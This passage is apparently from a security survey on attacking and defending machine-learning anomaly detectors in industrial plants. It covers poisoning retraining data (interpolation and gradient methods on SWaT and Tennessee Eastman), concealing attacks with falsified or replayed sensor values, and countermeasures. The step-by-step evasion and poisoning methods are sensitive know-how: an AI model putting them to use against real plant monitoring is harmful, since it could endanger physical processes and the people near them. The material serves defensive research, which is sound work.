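Suppose a tank is at the bottom of its normal range at a certain point in its cycle, and the detector scales this level to 0. The detector raises an alarm if a reading is more than 0.2 away from the expected value, and each weekly retraining moves the expected value halfway towards that week's readings. An attacker wants a reading of 1, the top of the range, to raise no alarm at this point. Each week, the attacker supplies a false reading 0.19 above the expected value, which raises no alarm and moves the expected value up by 0.095 at the next retraining. After nine weeks the expected value is about 0.86, so a reading of 1 is within the alarm limit. If the limit is 0.1 and the false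 readings are 0.09 above the expected value, the same attack takes 20 weeks.

A model this simple would expose the attack, because after three weeks it predicts 0.285 and a true reading of 0 would raise an alarm. A neural network can learn both the true pattern and the false one, because it learns combinations of many values. The hard part for the attacker is teaching it the false pattern without making it forget the true one.

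### The attacker's problem

Kravchik and colleagues describe this task as two optimisations, one nested inside the other. Write *A* for the planned attack, *P* for the poison, *D* for the rest of the training data, *V* for normal data set aside for checking, and *w* for the detector's weights. *E* is the squared reconstruction error, and *g* is the value that the detector compares with its threshold τ. The attacker has to

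choose P to minimise E(A, w*)

where w* is the w that minimises E(D and P together, w)

subject to g(P, w*) ≤ τ and g(V, w*) ≤ τ

The second line describes ordinary training, which the plant carries out without knowing that some of the data are false. The attacker wants the resulting detector to reconstruct the attack closely, so that the residuals are small. The last line requires that neither the poison nor normal data raise an alarm.

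The attacker can influence the detector's weights only through the poisoned data, so testing each candidate requires retraining the detector. To keep the work manageable, the researchers built up the poison one sample at a time. Each sample is a stretch of falsified data at least one process cycle long, because if a tank normally fills and empties in a regular rhythm, the data must still show that rhythm. The detector also examines overlapping sequences of readings, so each false value appears in several sequences and must fit its neighbours in all of them.

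The simpler of their two methods is interpolation. The attacker starts with the normal signal and moves it towards the attack signal, first trying half the distance between them. If the new signal would raise an alarm in the current detector, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the attacker adds the new signal to the poisoned data, the detector retrains, and the attacker continues from that signal, trying to cover a larger share of the remaining distance. The search ends when the attack signal no longer raises an alarm or the steps become negligibly small.

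The gradient method calculates which small change to the poison would most reduce the trained detector's error on the attack. This is hard because the poison acts through many weight updates, which the finished model does not store. The method recovers them by running the training backwards, adding up the poison's effect at each step. If the poison causes alarms on normal data, the method mixes in clean samples until the alarms stop.

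### Seven attacks on a water-treatment testbed

In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues tried both methods on data from SWaT. Their white-box attacker knew the detector's weights and retraining schedule but could falsify only one sensor, and the controller received the same false value as the detector. They chose seven attacks on tank levels and, for each, trained an autoencoder on the three or four signals involved. They gave up on any search that had not succeeded after 300 rounds.

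The table shows how many poison samples interpolation needed as the detector's input sequence grew from 2 time steps to 30.

| SWaT attack | Threshold | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: level rises slowly | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7: level jumps up | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 16: level falls slowly | 0.1 | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| 31: level drops | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
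| 32: level jumps up | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 33: level jumps up | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 36: level drops | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

A longer sequence gives the detector more context, so a false value must be consistent with more neighbouring values. The gradient method did no better overall. It failed on attack 31 at every length, and with 30 steps it hid only four of the seven attacks.

Lowering the threshold also helped the defender. At a threshold of 0.2, the two slow attacks needed only one or two samples at any sequence length, because they barely disturbed the detector. At 0.1, attack 16 succeeded only against the shortest sequence. As in the tank example, a lower threshold makes each step smaller and requires the detector to learn the attack more exactly for the attack to succeed.

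These defences reduced the detector's performance only slightly on SWaT. The average F1 score over all the recorded attacks fell from 0.846 with single time steps to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40. The threshold could be lowered to 0.05 before false alarms appeared. But SWaT covers only eleven days, and a plant that drifts for months may need a looser threshold. A tight threshold can also prevent the detector from adapting to an ageing pump, because readings that raise an alarm never enter the training data.

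The researchers also proposed running two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long, and raising an alarm if either does. For the larger of two attacks on synthetic signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoning samples against the short-sequence detector, 5 against the long-sequence one and 62 against the pair. They did not repeat this test on SWaT.

"Failed" in the table means only that 300 rounds were not enough. On synthetic signals, the researchers found that with unlimited time they could hide almost any attack that the network's output range allowed. But many of the synthetic attacks needed several times as much poisoned data as there was original training data. For a detector trained on a month of records, an attacker would have to falsify a sensor for months, during which an operator may notice or the plant's own drift may undo the poisoning.

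### An earlier test with the opposite result

A year earlier, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found the SWaT detector resilient to poisoning. They tested ten attacks, including the seven above, and could not hide any of them at full size. When they made the attacks smaller, four succeeded. One of these needed no poisoning because its residual was already below the threshold, and lowering the threshold stopped it. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped the other three.

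Neither longer sequences nor extra sensors can explain the difference. The 2020 detector used two-step sequences, and in 2021 interpolation hid all seven attacks at that length. For attacks 33 and 36, the later detector monitored the same four signals that had stopped the poisoning in 2020.

The researchers changed the attacks between 2020 and 2021. In 2020 they used the false readings recorded at the testbed, many of them far outside the normal range. In attack 32, a false tank level reading reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. The recording does not contain the true levels during the attacks, so in 2021 they recreated the attacks by altering normal records. The false level now differed from the true one by no more than the width of the normal range. They also dropped the three attacks on pressure and flow.

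The scaling of the data may also have mattered. Both studies took their network from the same earlier design. In 2021, the network's output could only lie between −1 and 1, and normal data was scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5. In 2020, normal data ran from 0 to 1. If the output had the same limit in 2020, the network could not have reconstructed a level of 1.8 to within 0.2, whatever poisoned data it was trained on. The researchers also trained the later detector to a much smaller error. No experiment has separated the effects of these changes.

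The later result is the better guide to what a careful attacker could do. The people who staged the SWaT attacks had no reason to keep their false readings plausible, but someone who wants a tank to overflow only has to report a low but plausible level. The 2020 study does show that poisoning cannot easily make wildly abnormal values look normal, but a fixed range check would catch those values anyway.

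### When the plant reacts to the poison

In all these experiments the researchers altered recorded data, so the plant never responded to the false readings. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, obtained broadly similar results on BATADAL and WADI, then used the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant simulator. Poisoning again usually worked on recorded signals from the simulator. Interpolation hid the attack in 52 of 60 combinations of attack, size and sequence length, and the gradient method hid it in 54.

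They then ran the attacks in the live simulation, where the controllers act on the falsified sensor readings. The attacker aimed to cause a shutdown that would start in another part of the plant after the false readings had stopped. In one attack, a sensor overstates the flow leaving a vessel. The controller closes the valve to compensate, and liquid builds up behind it. When the sensor reports correctly again, the valve opens and the surge pushes the next vessel past its safety limit.

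Poison resembles a weaker version of the attack, so it can cause milder forms of the same effects. In one test, the researchers ran an attack with and without four poison samples beforehand. After the poison, the plant shut down more often and in response to smaller false readings. An attacker could therefore shut down the plant while still poisoning the detector. The controllers also reacted to the poison, which changed other signals the detector was monitoring. Unless the researchers predicted those changes accurately, the poison itself raised alarms.

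To get round this, they trained two extra models for each attack, one to predict how the other signals would respond and one to predict whether a shutdown would follow. These predictions let them choose when to inject the poison and when to attack. They used a detector with a sequence length of 20, and they used only interpolation because the gradient method was too erratic.

| Simulated attack | Poison samples | Alerts without poison | Alerts after poison |
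|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| 3 | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 133 | 0 |

All four attacks shut the plant down. The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

The attack's success in all four trials may overstate its effectiveness, because the researchers searched extensively for attacks that would work. The controllers absorbed small and medium disturbances, while large ones tripped the plant at once. The shutdown predictors also relied on between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases per attack, and an intruder without a faithful simulation of the plant would probably do much worse. Poisoning did not affect the fixed safety limits, which stopped the process each time, but the attacker's goal in this experiment was to cause a shutdown.

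### Poison made for a different detector

So far the attacker has known the detector exactly. Kravchik and colleagues also tested poison made for one detector against another, using synthetic signals.

Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, offered only partial protection. According to the paper's text, poison made with plain gradient descent succeeded in 32 of 60 settings, and 13 of these successes (40 percent) carried over to one alternative optimiser and 9 (28 percent) to another. The paper's table, however, lists 16 successes in 30 settings. Out of 16, the same 13 and 9 would be 81 and 56 percent, so the attack would transfer considerably more often than the text suggests.

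Poison made for a short input sequence worked on a detector with a longer one in 18 of 20 combinations across the two methods. Poison made for a longer sequence worked on a detector with a shorter one in only 3 of 16, counting cases where the poison had worked on the attacker's own model. These results may not contradict the finding that longer sequences protect the detector, because in the transfer tests the researchers added all the poison to the training data at once, without checking whether the defender's detector would have raised an alarm on it. In a plant, a detector with a longer sequence might reject the poison before learning from it.

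In all 70 settings, poison made for the autoencoder failed to hide an attack from a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the whole sequence. The convolutional network's residuals fell about as much as the autoencoder's but stayed above the threshold. A plant might therefore gain more from pairing two different kinds of detector than from pairing two autoencoders, although an attacker who knew about both detectors could design the poison for both.

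### Models that several plants train together

Ozbek and colleagues observe that research on attacks against industrial detectors still concentrates on evasion. Poisoning during operation can also target models other than detectors. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes work on poisoning the environmental data that a model uses to predict a power station's output.

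Newer industrial research covers federated learning, in which several plants train one model. Each plant trains on its own records and sends only its weight changes to a central server, which combines them. A single compromised plant can then weaken the detector at all the others.

The usual defence is to compare the updates and give less weight to unusual ones. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, argue that this suits industry badly, because honest plants have different equipment and set points and their updates differ anyway. They check the training data instead. For a tank with cross-section *a*, the change in level ΔL over a short time Δt has to satisfy

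a × ΔL = (inflow − outflow) × Δt

to within a tolerance. If a plant's data break relations of this kind, the server refuses its update. A cryptographic proof lets each plant show that its data pass without revealing them.

In the main experiment, three of ten participants were malicious and presented recorded attacks in their data as normal operation. With nine such relations on SWaT data, the check removed 78 percent of the resulting loss in recall (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 97 percent), even though the attacker knew the relations and adjusted the poisoned data to satisfy them. The check rejected none of 25 honest datasets from three water systems.

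The protection depends on what the plant measures. The nine relations exposed 20 of SWaT's 35 attacks, so records of the other 15 could still pass. A plant could also submit honest data for checking and train on something else. The ten participants were simulated using data from different periods at one testbed, so it remains uncertain how well the method handles the differences between plants that motivated it.

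The same check could protect a single plant that retrains its own model, since an attacker who controls only the level sensor cannot change the flow readings to match. But if the check allows errors of up to 1 millimetre in each five-second interval, a false level could drift by 720 millimetres in an hour, so the check would also have to add up the errors over longer periods.

### Safeguards for retraining

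Many filters for poisoned data assume that only a small part of the data is bad. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that this assumption is a poor fit for models that learn from one batch after another. If a level sensor is compromised, every level reading in the week's batch may be false.

Scoring each new record for abnormality can also miss poisoned data. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) shows that an attacker who knows the true model of the system can alter the data used to design a controller so that the resulting controller destabilises the plant, while the data's anomaly scores stay the same. The scores are Mahalanobis distances, which measure how far a record lies from the average, allowing for how the variables vary together. Few intruders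 would have that knowledge of the system, but the result means that a normal score does not prove that data are free of tampering.

Drift detection software does not reliably detect poisoned data. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested it on models for networks of connected devices. When the attacker falsified labels, none of the drift alarms coincided with a poisoned sample. When the attacker added noise instead, alarms occasionally coincided with poisoned samples, in one case 1 alarm out of 24. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks designed for a malware classifier work differently against the drift detector used alongside it, so a plant would have to test its model and drift detector together.

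*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies models that balance their error on the newest batch against the distance from their previous weights. If an attacker keeps poisoning a fixed share of the batches and shifts the data consistently, no method of this type can guarantee that the model converges to the right answer in every case, because the poisoned data looks like genuine change. If the attacks are few, the system can compare two successive updates and freeze the model when they disagree. The study did not use industrial data, but the same problem can arise in a plant, where an attacker who alters readings gradually can produce the same trend as a worn pump.

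**Delayed acceptance** gives the plant time to discover an intrusion before the model learns from the affected data. Nijsse and colleagues cite an estimate from the security company Dragos that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside operational networks in 2025. A six-week delay would only match that average, and the stealthier intruders that Kravchik and colleagues consider may stay much longer.

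The delay also slows the attacker, because each new step has to wait until the model has learned the last one. In the tank example, with weekly retraining and an alarm limit of 0.2, holding every batch for six weeks lengthens the attack from nine weeks to 38. But the model's training data is then always at least six weeks old. That may be acceptable for a slowly ageing pump, but hardly for a boiler whose fuel changes daily.

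**Comparison with a frozen reference model** can catch poisoning done in small steps. The retrained detector can miss these steps because it checks each new batch against what it learned from previous ones, but comparing it with a copy that never retrains shows the total change. In the tank example, a limit of 0.3 on the total shift in the expected value would block the fourth retraining. Legitimate drift will eventually cross the limit too, so crossing it should prompt an investigation, and engineers have to renew the reference once they have confirmed the state of the plant.

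The reference can include examples of attacks as well as normal data. After each retraining, the plant would replay the attacks and reject the new model if it misses any that the old one caught. Good performance on normal data does not show that a model is free of poison. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) cites an experiment in which poisoning a few layers of a network planted a backdoor that worked up to 97 percent of the time without reducing accuracy on clean data. Replaying known attacks would not reveal an unknown trigger, but it would expose poison meant to hide an attack similar to one in the reference.

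Keeping plenty of verified old data in every training set should also help, although the model would adapt more slowly to real changes. On synthetic signals, Kravchik and Shabtai found that the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the amount of training data. Operators could also retrain less often. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) found that retraining only after detected drift was slightly less accurate than retraining on a schedule. If the same holds in plants, attackers would get fewer opportunities with little loss of accuracy, but malware and machinery change in different ways.

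**Human approval** has the least evidence to support it. *METANOIA* (2025), a study of intrusion detection on ordinary computer systems, mentions detectors that retrain under human guidance, but there seem to be no measurements of how often a reviewer would catch a poisoned batch of plant data. A reviewer who sees only the sensor's own trend has much the same information as the software. Approval is more useful if it requires a measurement that the attacker cannot alter, such as a technician's reading taken at the tank. By the fourth week of the tank example, a dipstick would immediately show that the true level is at the bottom of the normal range, while the sensor reports it almost halfway up.

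## False sensor values that evade process monitoring

An attacker who cannot influence a model's training can still evade the running model by changing the measurements it receives. The attacks in this section alter digital readings on their way to the detector or controller, but light, sound and electrical interference can also falsify a reading inside the sensor.

### What "imperceptible" means for process data

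Most research on evasion concerns images. The attacker changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the distance from the original image measures how well the change is hidden.

That measure does not suit process data. Zizzo and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* that false readings in a plant are visible, but their meaning depends on the state of many other sensors and actuators. An operator who sees a false tank level of 40 percent cannot tell from that number that the tank is nearly full.

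The detector raises an alarm when a reported level is too far from the level it expects. Suppose the true level is 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the attacker has been reporting lower levels for some time. From those reports and the flow readings, the detector expects 0.40. If its alarm threshold is 0.2, any value from 0.20 to 0.60 passes, while the true value of 0.95 would raise an alarm.

To evade monitoring, false readings need what *No Need to Know Physics* calls statistical, temporal and spatial consistency. Their average, spread and noise should resemble the real sensor's, and each reading should follow plausibly from the previous ones and agree with other sensors' readings at the same moment. Few detectors check all three kinds of consistency equally well.

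In general form, write *x* for the true measurements, *δ* for the attacker's changes and *g* for the value that the detector compares with its threshold τ. The attacker has to

find the smallest δ for which g(x + δ) ≤ τ

with δᵢ = 0 for every sensor i outside the attacker's control

The size of the change to sensor readings matters little in a plant, so Erba and colleagues had their attacker minimise the detector's reconstruction error directly, while keeping each false value within the sensor's normal range. An attack on an image classifier would instead aim to produce a different label.

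If the controller receives the false values too, the attacker must also ensure that the commands the controller computes from x + δ still cause the damage. Most studies leave this condition out.

### Why process data are harder to falsify than images

A plant's sensor readings come from several PLCs, and breaking into one PLC gives no control over the others, whereas an attacker who can alter one pixel of an image sent to a classifier can usually alter them all. Researchers therefore measure attacks that falsify sensor values mainly by the number of sensors the attacker must control. To evade detection, the false readings must agree with the true ones from the remaining sensors.

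Many detectors predict the next sensor reading from recent ones, compare the prediction with the reading that arrives, and then use that reading for their next prediction. An attacker who adjusts a false value to match one prediction therefore shifts the later predictions too, a difficulty that does not arise when altering a single image. Zizzo and colleagues examined this effect on data from SWaT, the Singapore water-treatment testbed. For one flow sensor, the adjustment that should have reduced the detector's error increased it once the predictions had shifted, and an adjustment in the opposite direction worked better. The attacker also has to get each value right the first time, because they cannot change a reading after sending it.

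An attacker can run a copy of the detector and report whatever value it predicts for a sensor, so the residual on that sensor is always zero. This requires no knowledge of the plant's physics, but other sensors can still reveal the anomaly.

With this method and a more general search, Zizzo and colleagues hid SWaT's recorded attacks from an LSTM detector by falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors. When the detector also monitored actuator states, they had to falsify an average of 3.74 of 26 variables. For one attack, falsifying a single flow sensor was enough. They assumed a strong attacker who had full knowledge of the detector and a model of the plant that was exact except for sensor noise. The attacker could start falsifying data up to 400 seconds before the physical attack began, and sent the false values only to the detector.

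### Hiding an anomaly with four sensors

Erba and colleagues studied how much a more limited attacker can achieve. They attacked the autoencoder that averages squared residuals, using data from the WADI testbed and their own version of the BATADAL dataset. As in the previous study, the controllers still received the true readings.

The white-box attacker had an oracle, a working copy of the detector that returned each sensor's residual for any input. At each time step, the attacker took the sensor with the largest residual, tried other values from its normal range and kept the one that lowered the average error most. The attacker repeated this until the error fell below the threshold or the attempts ran out. An attacker without inside knowledge would first have to build a surrogate model that imitates the detector.

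The black-box attacker knew only that the detector used deep learning, and never queried it. The attacker recorded normal traffic and trained a separate autoencoder on it. During the attack, the attacker fed the abnormal readings into this autoencoder and sent its output, which resembled normal operation, to the control room. A final step corrected impossible values, such as a pump reported as both off and turning.

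The next table shows the detector's recall on WADI, which was 0.68 without concealment. In the replay column, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day.

| Sensors falsified | Replay | White-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
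| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Those on one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The best-known result is the drop in recall from 0.68 to 0.12 with only four sensors. Erba and colleagues chose those sensors in the attacker's favour. For each attack, they took the ones that the same method had changed most often when free to change any. A real intruder can alter only the sensors that the compromised equipment handles. The last row, where the attacker can alter only the sensors on one PLC, is closer to that situation, and the white-box result there is just as low. But WADI has only three PLCs, so this attacker can probably still alter dozens of sensors. The black-box attacker did somewhat worse, with a recall of 0.45, when it could also read only the sensors on that PLC.

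It is also hard to tell how many attacks would have gone unnoticed, because recall counts time steps rather than attacks, and an operator may need only one alarm to start looking. At a recall of 0.12, a ten-minute attack would still trigger the alarm for about 72 seconds if the detections were spread evenly over all attacks. If they were concentrated in two or three attacks, the rest would have triggered no alarm.

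The black-box attack was faster, taking about 5 milliseconds per time step on WADI. The white-box search averaged 0.60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds. WADI produces new readings every second, so the white-box search would probably finish too late fairly often.

The black-box attacker did not need much data either. With a random tenth of the two weeks of normal WADI records, the attacker reduced the detector's recall to 0.24, lower than with all the records. For a twentieth of the records, or about 16 hours, the paper gives a recall of 0.24 in one place and 0.50 in another.

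The false data also worked against detectors of other designs. On BATADAL, when the attacker controlled all 43 variables, recall fell from 0.60 to 0.14 for the autoencoder, from 0.63 to 0.12 for an LSTM and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional network. When the attacker controlled four variables, recall fell less, to 0.49, 0.38 and 0.50 respectively. This transfer is unsurprising because the attacker imitated the plant rather than any particular detector, and all three detectors had learned from the same plant.

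Finally, the researchers installed the autoencoder at the WADI testbed and repeated five of the recorded manipulations, which lasted between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five without concealment and none with either method of concealment. This shows that an attacker can compute convincing values while the plant is running. However, the test was very small, and it provides little evidence about attackers with limited access, because the attacker controlled all 62 monitored sensors. The researchers also simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the network.

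### Why partial replay raises more alarms

Replay needs no computation and no knowledge of the detector. On BATADAL, it reduced recall to zero when the attacker controlled all 43 variables. When the attacker replayed only 25 of them, recall rose from 0.60 to 0.94, so the attempt to hide the attack made it easier to detect.

The replayed readings are consistent with each other because they all come from the same earlier day, but they conflict with live readings from the other sensors. For example, yesterday's recording might show a tank level falling while the outlet pump was running. If today's pump reading is genuine and the pump is off, the detector receives data showing a tank draining through a closed outlet, even though each reading is normal by itself.

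A rough count shows why the problem is worst when an attacker replays an intermediate number of sensors. Replaying *k* of *n* sensors creates k × (n − k) pairs in which one reading is old and the other current. On WADI, that makes 312 pairs for 4 replayed sensors, 720 for 10, 1,560 for 30 and 840 for 70. The recall in the table rises and falls in nearly the same way.

A plant should not count on detecting an attacker who replays only some of its sensors. In Erba and colleagues' tests on WADI, recall rose above its original level only when the attacker replayed between 15 and 60 of the 82 sensors. On BATADAL, replaying the sensors of a single PLC lowered recall to 0.36, perhaps because those sensors belong to the same part of the network and depend mostly on each other. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that replay increases the number of alarms unless the attacker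 controls at least 95 percent of the variables.

### Signals that no physical process would produce

All these attackers tried to produce believable data, but some detectors can be evaded without it. In *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2022) tested six detectors that learn directly from process data, using attacks that need no knowledge of the plant or the detector. They found the detectors generally vulnerable. For every detector, at least one of these generic attacks did better than earlier attacks designed for neural networks.

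*No Need to Know Physics*, the 2020 version of the study, gives the figures for four of the detectors. During each attack, the attacker replaced the sensor readings with replayed earlier readings, each sensor's average value, or random numbers with the same average and spread as the sensor's readings. The table shows recall when the attacker could replace everything the detector monitored.

| Detector | Original data | Replay | Constant average | Random numbers |
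|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the recent shape of one signal with training data | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Checks rules mined from sensors and actuators | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Predicts one sensor from its last 20 readings | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Classifies three sensors at two moments, 100 steps apart | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A pressure reading that stays exactly the same for hours would strike any experienced operator as odd, but three of the four detectors did not flag it. The rule-based detector missed it because many of its rules apply only after something has happened, for instance that a level should start to rise once a valve opens. If every reading is constant, the detector has no rule to apply. Attackers could also evade it with actuator states that do not exist, such as a pump state of 0.6, because these match no rule.

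Random numbers failed to evade the third detector because they fluctuate more than a real pressure does. Halving their spread reduced the detector's recall to below 0.01.

The fourth detector, a support vector machine, resisted evasion because it combines readings from several sensors at two moments. When the researchers removed the second moment, a constant value hid every attack. With both moments but only one sensor, all three methods worked. A version trained only on normal data was as robust as the original, which was also trained on examples of abnormal operation, so the protection came from combining readings across sensors and moments rather than from training on attacks. The original detector still missed a complete replay, but its recall was 0.77 when the attacker replayed only two of the three sensors.

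These figures are more useful for their pattern than for their exact values. The researchers had to rebuild two of the detectors from published descriptions and could not reproduce the rule-based detector's original results on SWaT or WADI. For the first detector, they read the alarm threshold off a graph. Two of the detectors each monitored only one sensor, a setup few plants would rely on.

### When the controller receives the same false value

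Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*. They found that an attacker could evade their detectors only by giving up the attack's physical effect.

In tests on eighteen SWaT attacks that used falsified sensors, a white-box attacker searched for changes to the false readings that would avoid an alarm. In one attack, a level sensor reported far too much water, so the controller let the tank run empty. When the detector monitored only that sensor, the search found readings that stayed high without raising an alarm. When the detector monitored one more variable, the search could avoid an alarm only by removing the false high level, which would have left the controller no reason to empty the tank. In another attack, on a flow sensor, the search failed even when the detector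 monitored only that sensor.

In this study the controller and the detector received the same readings, whereas in the studies by Zizzo and by Erba the attacker deceived only the detector. Zizzo's study is a particularly useful comparison because both studies used SWaT and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Zizzo and colleagues also attribute the negative result of earlier work of this kind to the attacker's access.

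An attacker who only needs to evade the detector can report a level that agrees with the readings from uncompromised flow meters. If the attacker also needs to mislead the controller, the reported level must be wrong, and the larger the error, the less it agrees with the flow readings.

But access cannot be the whole explanation, because the controller also received the false value in the one-sensor test, where evasion succeeded and the physical effect remained. The combination of shared readings and a second variable that had to agree with them stopped the attacker. Kravchik and Shabtai cite an experiment by Ghafouri and colleagues in which falsified measurements brought a reactor to a dangerous pressure while both a linear model and a neural network classified them as normal.

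The search was also narrower than the conclusion suggests. It began with attacks that other people had staged at the testbed without trying to hide them. In one set of tests, the attacker could change these readings by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every attempt failed. This result shows only that small corrections cannot disguise a crude attack. Kravchik and Shabtai had no access to the testbed, so they judged the physical effect from the readings, and they acknowledge that other attacks might have succeeded. Running the same attack against the same detector with and without the controller in the loop would settle the matter, but no one has done this yet.

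An attacker with access to the controller's side may also damage a process slowly. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a testbed that mixes liquids under the control of a commercial PLC. Their attacker had compromised the PLC, its input and output module, or the link between the two. Two cooperating programs learned by trial and error when and how to disturb the process. The disturbances affected the timing of messages rather than sensor values, and were meant to gradually wear out the actuators and spoil the product.

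Pasikhani and colleagues tested five neural-network detectors. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector reduced recall by 17 to 28 percent, one with partial knowledge by 29 to 69 percent, and one with full knowledge by 99.95 percent in the worst case. An attacker can therefore evade detection and still cause a physical effect, at least when the effect builds up slowly and the detector is a neural network. The method suits processes such as blending and filtration, where small delays are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The researchers expect it to work less well in fast motion control and safety loops, where even a few milliseconds matter. They did not test detectors based on physical relations.

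### Defences against an attacker who knows about them

**Physical invariants** are relations that must hold whenever the plant is working, such as the balance between a tank's level and its flows. Their usefulness depends on how the detector obtains them. The mined rules described above are also called invariants, and an attacker who replayed or froze 4 of 43 variables, without knowing the rules, reduced that detector's recall from 0.47 to about 0.01. A balance equation is stricter because it applies at every moment, whether or not a valve has just moved.

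An attacker who knows the equation can still satisfy it by controlling every sensor in it. Constant averages would even satisfy a tank's balance automatically, because average inflow equals average outflow over a long period. Two simple checks would help by rejecting actuator states that do not exist and raising an alarm when a normally noisy sensor's reading stops changing. Neither would detect a complete replay.

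The best evidence that such equations help against an informed attacker is still the poisoning experiment by Nijsse and colleagues. Its main limit also applies to evasion: an attack that violates none of the equations goes unnoticed. *White box concealment attacks against anomaly detectors for cyber physical systems* shows that an attacker with full knowledge can also evade detectors that do not use neural networks, so replacing the network with another method does not by itself prevent evasion.

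How much an invariant limits the attacker also depends on how the detector treats small errors. A fixed threshold of 0.2 lets an attacker keep a reading wrong by 0.19 indefinitely. A cumulative sum, usually called CUSUM, adds up the residuals *r* after subtracting an allowance *b* for ordinary noise:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + r(t) − b)

The cumulative test subtracts an allowance from the error at each step, adds the result to a running total S, and raises an alarm when S passes a limit. With an allowance of 0.05 and a limit of 0.5, an error of 0.19 adds 0.14 at each step and causes an alarm at the fourth. The attacker can sustain an error of only 0.05 without detection. *No Need to Know Physics* describes work by Urbina and colleagues in 2016 that compared the two approaches against an attacker who knew the model, the test and the thresholds. They measured how far this attacker could push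 the process per unit of time without detection, at a given rate of false alarms, and the cumulative test did better. This measure is fairer than recall on recorded attacks because it accounts for an attacker who adapts. But the constant average in the table above also evaded a cumulative test, because that detector watched only one sensor and the residuals stayed small.

**Sensor-noise fingerprints** identify a sensor by the pattern of its measurement errors, which depends on its hardware. *No Need to Know Physics* describes a version by Ahmed and colleagues in which software predicts the plant's state and a classifier examines the noise left after subtracting the prediction from the measurements. The designers assumed an attacker who knows the plant's dynamics and the detection method. A fingerprint should expose a constant value, a substituted sensor and probably the smooth output of an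 autoencoder. It should be much less effective against replay, because a recording from the genuine sensor contains that sensor's noise. Ageing also changes a sensor's noise, so the fingerprints need updating, which gives a patient attacker the opportunity described in the previous section.

**Ensembles** combine several detectors so that one may catch an attack that evades another. Kravchik and Shabtai recommend running a convolutional network and an autoencoder together, mainly because they detect ordinary attacks well. The transfer results on BATADAL suggest that this adds little against a black-box attacker who controls all the readings. If any one of the autoencoder, LSTM and convolutional network could raise the alarm, their joint recall would be between 0.18 and 0.44 on the concealed data, compared with at least 0.67 without concealment. The convolutional network did, however, resist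 every poisoning attack made for the autoencoder. An ensemble is likely to gain more from detectors that check different kinds of consistency than from several networks trained on the same normal data.

**Adversarial training** adds attacks to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not apply to their type of detector, which learns only from normal operation. Pasikhani and colleagues use it by training attacking programs to evade the detector and training the detector on the results. They report that this makes the detectors more robust. Such training prepares a detector for an attacker whose goals and access the defender has chosen. A convincing test would use a new attacker with different access and full knowledge of the trained detector.

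A variant that needs less computation adds random noise to the detector's input. Kravchik and Shabtai found that this made evasion even harder, because the attacker prepares the false data against one sample of noise and the detector then uses another. An attacker who knows this can prepare data that work for many samples at once, but the search takes longer.

**Authentication** addresses complete replay, the one attack that nearly every detector missed. If each sensor signs its readings and includes the time, an intruder on the network cannot alter them or resend old ones undetected. Erba and colleagues accept that full authentication would prevent their attack but point to its cost, and many older industrial devices do not support it. A control system can also add small random variations to its commands and check that the measurements respond to them, which replayed measurements would not.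 Erba and colleagues excluded this active checking from their study, so their results do not show how well it would work. Neither method helps if the attacker has taken over the sensor itself or the computer that runs the detector.

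## Physical interference with sensors and inspection cameras

Sound, light or a radio signal can change the voltage inside a sensor before it is converted to a number. If the sensor signs its readings, the false reading still carries a valid signature. The network traffic looks normal, and the controller and the anomaly detector receive the same false reading and handle it like a true one. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out that cryptography can protect the digital link but cannot authenticate the measurement itself.

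Cameras share this weakness. Without touching the camera, someone can also mark the object in front of it so that a model misjudges an accurate picture.

### From a physical quantity to a number

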